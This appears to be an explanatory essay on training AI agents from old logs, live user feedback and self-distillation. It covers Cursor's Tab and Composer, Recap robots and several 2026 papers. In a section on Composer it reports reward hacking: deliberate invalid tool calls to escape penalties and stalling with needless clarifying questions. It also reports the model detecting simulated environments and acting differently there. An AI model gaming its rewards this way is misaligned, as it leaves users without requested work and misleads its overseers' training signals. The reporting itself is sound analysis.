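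Even data that records actions can mislead a model if it omits the circumstances in which they were taken. If a firm gives its most difficult clients to its best accountant, her books may be reopened more often than anyone else's. A model trained on records that don't show how difficult each client was will then rate her methods as bad. More records of the same kind would make it more confident in that error.

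### Getting more out of a fixed record

A cautious learner can try to earn more reward while staying close to the recorded behaviour. The training objective subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from it. The best policy under this objective is

new probability ∝ recorded probability × exp(advantage / β)

where the advantage says how much better an action turned out than the recorded average. Suppose 25% of the recorded attempts at a task succeeded, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β = 1, the new policy would succeed about 48% of the time, and with β = 0.25 about 95%. An action that never occurs in the records keeps a probability of zero, however promising it might seem. A smaller β trusts the rewards more, including the lucky ones.

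*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) uses this relation to train a model without importance weights. The method trains the model until the logarithm of each new-to-old probability ratio matches the advantage divided by β. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) argues that objectives of this kind succeed partly because the policy they train toward can be more conservative than the formula suggests. It also warns that the result depends heavily on how the developer scales the advantages.

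A learner needs a value function to judge individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a state as the total reward an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. A second function gives the expected total if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. The difference between the two is the action's advantage. For an accountant, the value might be the chance that the books will not have to be reopened. If reconciling the accounts raises that chance from 70% to 85%, and entering a cost under the wrong heading then lowers it to 60%, the first action has an advantage of 0.15 and the second has an advantage of −0.25.

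This matters for real work because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and a company closes its March books only once. A value function can learn from other months and other companies what result to compare that attempt with, if the training data include enough of them.

A third technique is to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. During training, the model learns to predict the action from the situation and the label. After training, its input always includes the "better" label. The training data can therefore include mistakes as examples of poor actions without teaching the model to make them by default.

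A much simpler alternative to offline reinforcement learning is to keep the successful traces and imitate them. For short tasks with plenty of clean successes, this is hard to beat, but it wastes data when good work is scattered across imperfect attempts. If a job has 20 stages and people do each one well 80% of the time, only about one trace in 87 will be flawless, even though 80% of all the stages are worth copying. Imitating every job that ended well would keep more data, but the model would also copy the mistakes in those jobs. Offline reinforcement learning can pick out the good stages if its value function can distinguish them from the bad ones.

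### Recap: robots that learn from mixed records

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combined these techniques at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their method, Recap, trained two-armed robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Recap uses three kinds of data: demonstrations by people who operate the robot remotely, the robot's own attempts, and, much as in DAgger, corrections by an operator who takes over when an attempt goes wrong.

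Training begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. A value function learns to predict, from camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until the task is done. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large extra penalty for failure. Suppose the function predicts 100 more steps when the robot picks up a shirt. If it predicts 80 ten steps later, instead of the expected 90, the robot's actions have an advantage of +10. If the robot has crumpled a sleeve and the prediction is 130, the advantage is −40.

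Recap then adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the robot model's input and trains it on all the data. It labels every human correction as positive. The robot then attempts more tasks with the positive label in its input, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and both models are trained again on the larger dataset. Each round of training starts from the original pretrained models, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift.

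On espresso and the more varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on everything except the varied laundry. Some of the gain came without human corrections. In two rounds of 300 attempts each at folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot learned only from its own successes and failures and completed about 50% more items per hour. In a stricter test, the baseline often failed by folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

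Amin and colleagues also compared Recap with advantage-weighted regression, a method that largely ignores poor actions, so it resembles imitating the best traces. Trained on the same robot data, it succeeded reasonably often but worked more slowly than Recap. PPO, a close relative of GRPO, was stable on these older data only if its updates were very small, and it did much worse than Recap. These results are direct evidence that labelled mistakes are worth keeping, but they cover only one laundry task, and the weighted-regression run started from a model without Recap's form of pretraining.

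In Recap, the robot tries some of the untried actions between rounds, so their results don't have to be estimated forever. But it explores mostly through random variation and human intervention, and people have to score the attempts and reset the scene. An office agent would need someone to do similar work, and some of its outcomes would take months to appear instead of minutes.

### From hours-old attempts to months-old logs

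Labs already train on slightly old data because processors sit idle when a batch has to wait for its slowest attempt. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by training the model on attempts that an earlier version started. When Tian and colleagues raised the permitted lag in such a system from 4 updates to 1,024, the share of time the training processors spent waiting fell from 24.2% to 0.6%. The run took 17.4 hours instead of 22.3, and accuracy hardly changed.

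That lag of 1,024 updates amounted to only about 3 to 13 hours in their main experiments. In a post about M2PO, Zheng and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that tolerates stale data could reuse massive amounts of past trajectories.

How stale a lab's own logs are depends less on their age than on how much the model has changed since they were recorded. A released model's weights don't change, so if the lab resumes training from those weights, a three-month-old log is still on-policy at the first update. The mismatch grows as training continues, as it does in μ-GRPO's long stages. If the lab has since built a new base model, even last week's logs come from what is effectively a different model.

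If the data came from another company's model, the importance weight may be impossible to compute, because the logs usually contain the text but not each token's probability. Records of human work have no such probabilities. Recap shows a way around this, since its labels require only an estimate of how good an action was, whether a person or a model took it. The experiments with Qwen and Llama models don't test that case, because each model was trained on data from its own earlier versions.

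The work may also have changed since the data were recorded. Gazi and colleagues, who study systems such as health apps that send people prompts, point out that users and technology can differ so much between deployments that even extensive old data no longer fit. An agent trained on last year's logs may learn a refund policy that the company has since dropped. Cursor keeps its data on-policy by training on data from the current version of its model as people use it.

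## Learning from users while the product runs

Cursor's version of live learning updates a model every few hours using data from its latest use. Some researchers want to go much further and make real-world experience the main source of an AI system's abilities.

### The era of experience

The best-known case for this is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, a central figure in the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a co-founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. A fixed method of generating synthetic data only delays the problem, because the model outgrows it. An agent that learns from its own actions keeps getting new data, because as it improves it reaches situations it hadn't reached before.

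They want agents to learn from one long stream of experience. A health agent connected to a user's watch could follow her sleep and exercise for months, and recommend changes that make the first week worse if they help by the tenth. Today's assistants mostly work within a session and carry little from one to the next.

They also want "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of an action. If an agent proposes a cake recipe, someone who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good, but an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess. An agent trained on experts' guesses can't discover a recipe that experts would underrate. This objection applies to the rubrics professionals write for simulated office work, but much less to coding environments, where the grader runs the program.

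One grounded signal would be a poor guide, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines several. For a user who wants to get fitter, the function might weigh her heart rate, sleep and steps, and it would change if she said she was unhappy with the results. The agent would then learn mostly from these automatic measurements, with a little feedback from her to guide it.

Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human-made proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows how much a model can improve through practice, but a proof checker is close to an ideal simulated environment because it is cheap to run, easy to reset, and checks proofs reliably. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents trained in simulators,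 including AlphaGo's successors, never progressed to open-ended problems. They expect agents that learn from streams of real-world experience to do so, but they have no comparable result from such an agent.

Sutton has since argued more strongly against simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast with his former student Khurram Javed, he calls synthetic data a big mistake. Both hold what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it is full of other agents. Sutton, who was talking to investors, pointed out that he could not learn what they were thinking from any synthetic data.

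One of the hosts objected that the newest self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that their engineers had to keep finding and correcting the simulator's errors, and he would rather the agent did that itself. He is happy for agents to practise in simulators as long as they learn those simulators from their own experience. His complaint about the labour is fair, but he didn't dispute that the cars learned to drive. Labs have shown that they will pay for such labour, so his objection matters most where the engineers don't know what a correct simulator would look like.

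### What the new companies have said

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto to build agents that learn while they operate. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* describes the lab's long-term goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving to start Core Automation, also considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

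Silver's own company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money behind it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised a $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. In September the company confirmed six senior hires but declined to comment further. Three of the six had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at StarCraft II.

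Ineffable Intelligence's partners describe a plan that sounds more like training in simulation than learning from customers. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who invested in the company, describe an agent with no pretraining and no human examples that learns "in a world built to teach it". NVIDIA, which is designing the training infrastructure with Ineffable, describes models that learn through simulation and experience. If those descriptions are accurate, one of the leading advocates of learning from experience is starting with a very ambitious simulated environment.

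### The computing that serves customers

Patel argues for live learning on the grounds that current practice is wasteful. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing goes to inference (running finished models for customers) and complains that none of it improves the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given one classroom case study after another but is never allowed to take an internship. A lab finds out what people really ask for, and which mistakes its model tends to make, only in deployment.

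Customers pay for that computing, so it is hardly wasted commercially. How much compute a lab would save by training on their sessions depends on the share it now uses to generate practice attempts. For Olmo 3, generating text took 5 to 14 times as much compute as training on it, so taking the attempts from customers' sessions would save 83 to 93% of the total. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Cursor's Composer 2 model, thinks such ratios mostly reflect badly optimised open-source software. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says that generation should in theory need only a third as much compute as training, which would reduce the saving to 25%.

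These savings are upper limits, because a customer's session arrives without a grade and nobody can rerun it from the same starting point. Patel's stronger argument is about the information in the sessions, and Cursor's two products trained on live use show what it takes to extract it.

### Tab: learning when to say nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and she presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Across all users, it runs over 400 million times a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wanted to reduce unwanted suggestions, which break a programmer's concentration. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what she will type next, and in those cases Tab should show nothing.

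GitHub's Copilot appears to have handled this in 2022 with a small separate model, which scored each suggestion using 11 features and hid it if the score fell below 15%. Cursor trained the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

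0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is +0.15, so the model should show it. At 10%, the average is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

The training method, known as policy gradient, estimates which change to the weights would raise the average reward:

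change ∝ average of [reward × gradient of log π(a | s)]

Here, s is the state of the code, a is what the model did, and π(a | s) is the probability it gave to doing that. The formula is exact only if the actions come from the policy being updated. Once Tab has stopped making a certain kind of bad suggestion, training on old data would still penalise Tab for it and would include few examples of what Tab does now. Cursor therefore has to give each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, or about 25 to 33 million requests at Tab's traffic.

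The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to about 54. Programmers got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, but these figures are much weaker evidence that Tab became better at writing code.

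RLinf, an open-source team, tried to reproduce Cursor's method. Its paper *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified editor plugin that reports a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. But the team lacked enough real users, so a DeepSeek model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above a Qwen model 20 times its size that hadn't received this training. The experiment shows that the training loop works with a consistent judge, but it can't confirm Cursor's result because no programmers judged the suggestions.

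### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch anything that has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

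Cursor gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users at the same time in an A/B test. The live-trained version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Improvements of this size are plausible and commercially useful, but Cursor published neither the starting rates nor the number of users. If the changes are relative, an 80% survival rate for edits would have risen to about 81.8%, and a 10% rate of dissatisfied messages would have fallen to about 9.7%. Nobody outside the company has checked the results, and the first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they may overstate how much it helped.

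Cursor does not report what the same money would have achieved in simulation, which a lab choosing between methods would also want to know. It later used far more synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, so live learning has evidently not replaced simulated practice, even at the company that has described live learning in the most detail.

### One attempt at each request

In simulation, Cursor can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a user's request gets only one attempt. Imagine that half of all requests are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. In a group of attempts at an easy task, each success scores 0.1 above the group's average. If the lab can only compare that success with the overall average of 50%, the success scores 0.5 above average, which is too much credit for an easy task. Such errors cancel out over enough requests,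 but they add a lot of noise.

Users add more noise, since someone may delete a good edit because her manager has cancelled the feature. By a common rule for planning A/B tests, distinguishing a survival rate of 81.8% from one of 80% takes roughly 7,500 edits per version. Detecting an improvement a tenth as large would take about 750,000, a hundred times as many, and a single training step may well produce an even smaller improvement. This is why Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress. They keep the data on-policy, or nearly so, because older data would make a noisy objective even harder to optimise and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

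Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live training is currently quite inefficient because each step is very large and the processors sit idle for long periods while Cursor waits for data from the new version. Asynchronous training in simulation avoids most of this waiting.

Live learning also can't turn a poor model into a good one, because people won't use a poor model and so it gets no feedback. Cassano's team first trains Composer in simulation to reason, call tools and write correct code. A failed attempt there wastes some computing instead of annoying a customer, so the model can also practise on tasks it nearly always fails. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks, interviewed alongside Cassano, called live training the cherry on top, and Cassano hoped it would one day contribute more.

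### How Composer gamed its users' feedback

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to deliberately make invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands to read a file, when it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid call. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting a task that the model fails four times in five would bring an average reward of −0.6. An invalid call removed the attempt from the data, which was in effect a reward of 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

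Composer also learned to answer risky requests with clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. This was harder to spot than the other trick because Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward didn't limit how often it asked, and without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate was stable, though it doesn't describe the change.

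The same reward of zero that led Tab to stay silent led Composer to stall. The programmer loses nothing when Tab stays silent, since she hadn't asked for a suggestion, but stalling is a problem in Composer because she had asked it to do something.

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger danger in live training, where the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and converts the data. They also think it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. That is true when a user receives a broken program, but her annoyance corrects the model only if Cursor records it and the reward reflects it. In the case of the questions, Cursor says its own monitoring caught the problem. Users may also reward things that are bad for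 them, such as flattery, which a later section discusses.

### The user as the missing part of the simulation

Cursor accepts these difficulties mainly because it can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer. Composer's users give vague instructions, change their minds after seeing a first version, and interrupt. A lab can have another model play the user, but the agent will then learn to expect whatever that model gets wrong about people. Live training avoids this error because it uses real people.

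Simulated computers are not perfect either. Cassano says Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment, and then tries tricks it doesn't use in production. To make this less likely, Cursor built its own system for starting virtual machines that resemble users' computers as closely as possible. The system can start 100,000 of them at a time.

The argument supports training agents in simulation for some skills and with real users for others. A test suite can check whether a program works, so agents can learn that more cheaply in simulation. Only users can show whether they wanted a two-line fix or a rewrite. It is less clear how much of agents' remaining weakness comes from misjudging what users want. The modest A/B results don't settle this, because they come from an early version of the method.

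### When feedback takes a day

Cursor's business suits live learning unusually well. Tab has the same objective for every user, gets feedback within seconds and receives hundreds of millions of requests a day. Composer's tasks vary more, but users usually respond within an hour. Patel observes that every successful product of this kind has had to learn the same thing across millions of users. Javed considers Tab and Composer real continual learning, but finds the method very inefficient for anyone who has to compete with 100,000 other people to teach the model something specific.

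Longer tasks delay each update because the data take longer to collect. If a service has 10,000 agents working at any moment and its developer needs 50,000 finished tasks for each update, the data arrive in five hours when a task takes an hour, and in five days when it takes a day. Cassano's team has been shortening Composer's update cycle while it looks for stable settings, but he expects the cycle to lengthen again as the agent takes on longer tasks.

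The developer could release updates more often than that, but if it released one every five hours, four or five newer versions would come out before a day-long task finished. The developer would then be training on data from an old version of the model. The previous section described remedies for this, but researchers have mostly tested them with automatic grading, which is far less noisy than users' feedback.

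On longer tasks, each result also depends on more actions. A thumbs-down after an hour may concern a few dozen steps. In simulation, Cursor already has Composer summarise its own work and continue for millions of tokens, and a verdict at the end of such a session gives little indication of which decision was wrong. Jackson and colleagues do expect feedback on long tasks to be clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work rather than one edit. That would make each verdict more reliable, but it wouldn't show which actions led to the result.

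Silver and Sutton hope to revive value functions, including ways to estimate them before a stream of experience has ended. But training a value function requires tasks with known outcomes, which are scarce when outcomes take months. Even in programming, a security hole introduced by an edit can go unnoticed for half a year.

### Rewards from physical experiments

Some companies want to take rewards from physical measurements instead of from users. Brian Zhan, an investor at Striker Venture Partners, made the case for this approach in an invited talk at ICML 2026, *The RL Environment Land Grab*. He argues in the abstract that environments can be gamed because their builders put their own opinions into them, while the durable signal comes from the world itself. He names Periodic Labs, which works on automated materials discovery and rewards its models with experimental results, and Skild, which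 trains robots on real-world feedback.

Results from physical experiments are harder to game than users' approval, although a model can still exploit a badly calibrated instrument. The greater difficulty is that experiments are slow. Silver and Sutton note that physical experience can't arrive faster than the world produces it, and suggest that this may slow AI systems' self-improvement. A laboratory that ran 100 day-long experiments in parallel would complete 36,500 a year. At that rate, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take about 145 years. Silver and Sutton mention that a materials simulator could provide rewards for an agent looking for stronger materials, and a laboratory could use one to choose the few candidates worth making.

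## Moving what a session taught back into the weights

Cursor can learn from live use because many programmers teach its models the same things. Patel hopes for a model that learns from one customer. Models already learn this way quickly within a session. For example, an agent told once that a supplier ignores emails will phone instead. But that correction is only in the model's context, and the next session starts from the same weights.

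In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel suggests moving such lessons into the weights through on-policy self-distillation. The method is attractive because nobody has to build a grader. If the model learned the right things during the session, a developer can train the ordinary model to act as the experienced one would. In Patel's picture of late 2027, the user still judges each week's work with a thumbs up or down, and the base model learns only from the weeks that got a thumbs up.

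### One model as teacher and student

In distillation, a student model learns to match the predictions of a teacher model. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher's input includes the session's history.

In each training step, the student first attempts a task without the history. The teacher then processes that attempt with the history in its input. Without writing its own answer, it computes the probability of every possible token at each point in the attempt. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which stay fixed during the update so that the teacher can't come to match the student by ignoring the history.

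The usual measure of the distance between them is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position in the attempt, it is

loss = Σ p_student(w) × log[p_student(w) / p_teacher(w)]

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and the agent is deciding how to reach the supplier who ignores emails.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
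|---|---|---|---|
| email | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 × log(0.70/0.20) = +0.88 |
| call | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 × log(0.20/0.70) = −0.25 |
| wait | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The loss is about 0.63. If an update moves the student to 0.45 each for "email" and "call", the loss falls to 0.17. It reaches zero when the two columns match.

Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so it does little to teach words the student would almost never write. Suppose the session taught the agent a supplier's name, and the teacher gives that name a probability of 70% while the student gives it 0.1%. Forward KL, which weights words by the teacher's probability, would push the name up about 90 times as hard. This difference matters for learning on the job, where much of what the agent learns is new names and facts.

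### Between imitation and reinforcement learning

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service, compares where the text comes from and how often the model gets feedback in three training methods. The last row of the table adds self-distillation.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
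| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | At every token | Good examples |
| Reinforcement learning | The student | One score per attempt | A grader |
| On-policy distillation | The student | At every token | A better model as teacher |
| On-policy self-distillation | The student | At every token | Useful extra information for the teacher |

The student learns from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, but the feedback also shows where it made them. In one example from Thinking Machines, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher penalises the words that begin this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from what came before.

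The example also shows that the teacher's feedback becomes less useful after an early mistake, because the teacher is then judging steps on a path it would never have taken. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards.

Dense feedback can save a lot of compute. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which raised a small model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, and to 74.4% with 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation. But the distillation relied on a larger teacher model that could already solve such problems. An agent working in a company has no such teacher and has to rely on itself and what it learned in the session.

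Patel also considers supervised training on the session's transcript, which doesn't require a better model. He objects that people don't get better at a job by memorising a transcript of every working day. Self-distillation should teach only what changes the model's behaviour.

### Learning from error messages

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to programming problems. When a program fails, the tests often return a message describing the error, such as a division by zero on line 73, and the input that caused it. GRPO reduces this to a score of 0. In their method, SDPO, the teacher reads the message, along with a successful attempt at the same problem if the student has produced one.

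Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 27.9% of 131 competition problems before training on them, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training used a random half of the tests that decided the final score, so the gain may be smaller on new problems.

Some of the improvement came from the content of the messages. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's feedback into one number per attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less than when each token got its own feedback.

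Another of their experiments is closer to learning on the job. They gave the model one problem at a time and updated its weights after each failure. Each problem was so hard that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving it in 64 attempts. The updates gave the model the same chance of finding a solution as repeated sampling or a long conversation, in a third as many attempts. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from failures alone, because the teacher reads the error messages. But it still needed a grader, in the form of software that ran the code and recognised a correct answer.

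### Learning from expert examples

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used no score and gave the teacher an expert's worked example instead. As in DAgger, the student learns from its own attempts, but the expert doesn't have to comment on each new one.

One test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for Qwen2.5-7B to have seen in pretraining. The model answered 80% of new questions fully correctly after supervised training on questions and answers about them, and 89% after self-distillation. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%. So the method can teach new facts as well as habits. The researchers got their best results with forward KL, although their theory favored reverse KL.

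A model that had the right article in its input did slightly better, with 91% and 100%. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised training and four times as long, because the student has to write its own attempts.

### Training on 14,000 real conversations

Users rarely supply expert examples, but they do complain. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and repeats the instruction. With the repeated instruction in its input, the teacher gives the unwanted words a lower probability. If the user moves to a new subject instead, the teacher's probabilities hardly change, so the exchange has little effect on training.

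The researchers used 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These conversations came from a subset of about 3% of WildChat, selected for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. In another run, the researchers used 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
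|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest and nearly disappear without the selection, so a developer who uses this method still has to find the conversations worth learning from. The gains also don't come from copying better models. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the selected conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Self-distillation on the same conversations instead raised it to 46.1, though the model got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

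Other models had written the replies in these conversations, so the data was off-policy. To study learning from a single user during a conversation, the researchers had a language model play someone who wanted short, casual answers. A judge model preferred the updated Qwen3-4B to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference, the model adapted to the new one.

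This is some evidence against Patel's worry that one user provides too little data to change the weights usefully. But Qwen3-4B could already write short, casual answers and only had to learn to prefer them. To learn how a company closes its books, a model would need many new facts, and a real user's feedback would be less consistent than a simulated one's.

### Training without access to the user's software

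A developer usually can't rerun a customer's work, because the software and data are on the customer's side. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a method for this situation. The customer's side only collects traces. On the server, the model reads them one after another and writes down general lessons, which become the teacher's extra information. The student starts from a point in a recorded trace and writes only the next turn, so the server never has to work out what would have happened afterwards. The developer then sends the updated model back to the customer, and the cycle repeats.

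The researchers tested this on two small text games without telling the model the rules. In Frozen Lake, the model has to cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. The table gives the success rates in the first round.

| Game and model | Source of the teacher's information | No experience | Information in the context | After the weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
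| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Raw traces | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Lessons from the traces | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Lessons from Qwen3-4B's traces | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Lessons from its own traces | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Lessons helped much more than raw traces, which had almost no effect once training was over. This complicates the simplest version of Patel's proposal, where the teacher has the whole session in its context. A person or a model may first have to work out what the session taught. The small model also did better with lessons from its own games than with a larger model's lessons, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too hard for it to follow.

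Dong and colleagues used 1,280 or 6,400 traces per round, far more than one employee's week would produce. The Frozen Lake test may also have been too easy to show much generalisation. The grid has nine squares and two holes, so if the start and goal are in opposite corners, as in the game's original rules, only 21 maps are possible. The 128 test maps would then include many repeats and probably overlap with the training maps.

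### CLaaS: one attempt at each situation

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system that comes closer to the conditions of live work. An agent gets one attempt at each situation in a series. The system stores these attempts and uses them for up to 50 weight updates while the agent keeps working. It regularly loads the new weights into the running model. The updates change only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

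The experiment put Qwen3-8B in 100 situations where it was supposed to follow several complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Before training, Qwen3-8B resisted 27.2% of the time. The next table compares several ways of learning from the attempts.

| Method | Success on situations still to come | Final success on all situations | Forgetting (percentage points) |
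|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts kept in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The first column is the fairest test, because the final score includes situations the agent had already trained on. Self-distillation scores highest there by a wide margin, and all three methods that changed the weights beat keeping the attempts in the context. But the context method ended up below the untrained agent, so a better way of choosing or summarising the earlier attempts might narrow the gap.

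Fallah and colleagues present CLaaS as a prototype. In their experiment, a program still checked whether the agent had followed the rules, and there were no real users. The results show that a model can learn from unrepeated attempts if it reuses each one many times, but they don't show that it can do so without a grader.

### When the teacher knows too much

The most serious technical objection is that the student may learn to act as though it had the teacher's information. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which can read images, on reasoning problems with a teacher that could see a correct solution. The trained model began to mention a "reference solution" that was not in its input. In one case it rechecked its calculation because, it claimed, the reference solution was "No". Such leaks became more frequent throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy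 peaked after 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw a milder form, in which the student began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." though it had been given no text. They suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the training loss, which they admit is only a workaround.

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to a part of the loss that training can't remove:

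training loss = loss against the average teacher + information the hidden material gives about the next token

Suppose half of a company's clients pay by card and half by bank transfer, and the task doesn't reveal which applies. The teacher is given the client's file, so it assigns the correct method a probability of 100%. The student does best by assigning each method 50%, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, under the forward KL used in this analysis. Every example still pushes the student towards one answer. These pushes cancel on average, but not within each small batch, so the student can start to memorise which answer belongs to which task.

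This harms a mathematics model, because it learns to guess a hidden solution instead of working one out. It could be useful for a company's agent, which should learn facts such as how a client pays. But the same loss would also train the agent to remember the client's account balance on the day of the session, which will soon be out of date. Extracting general lessons first, as Dong and colleagues did, might filter out some of these details.

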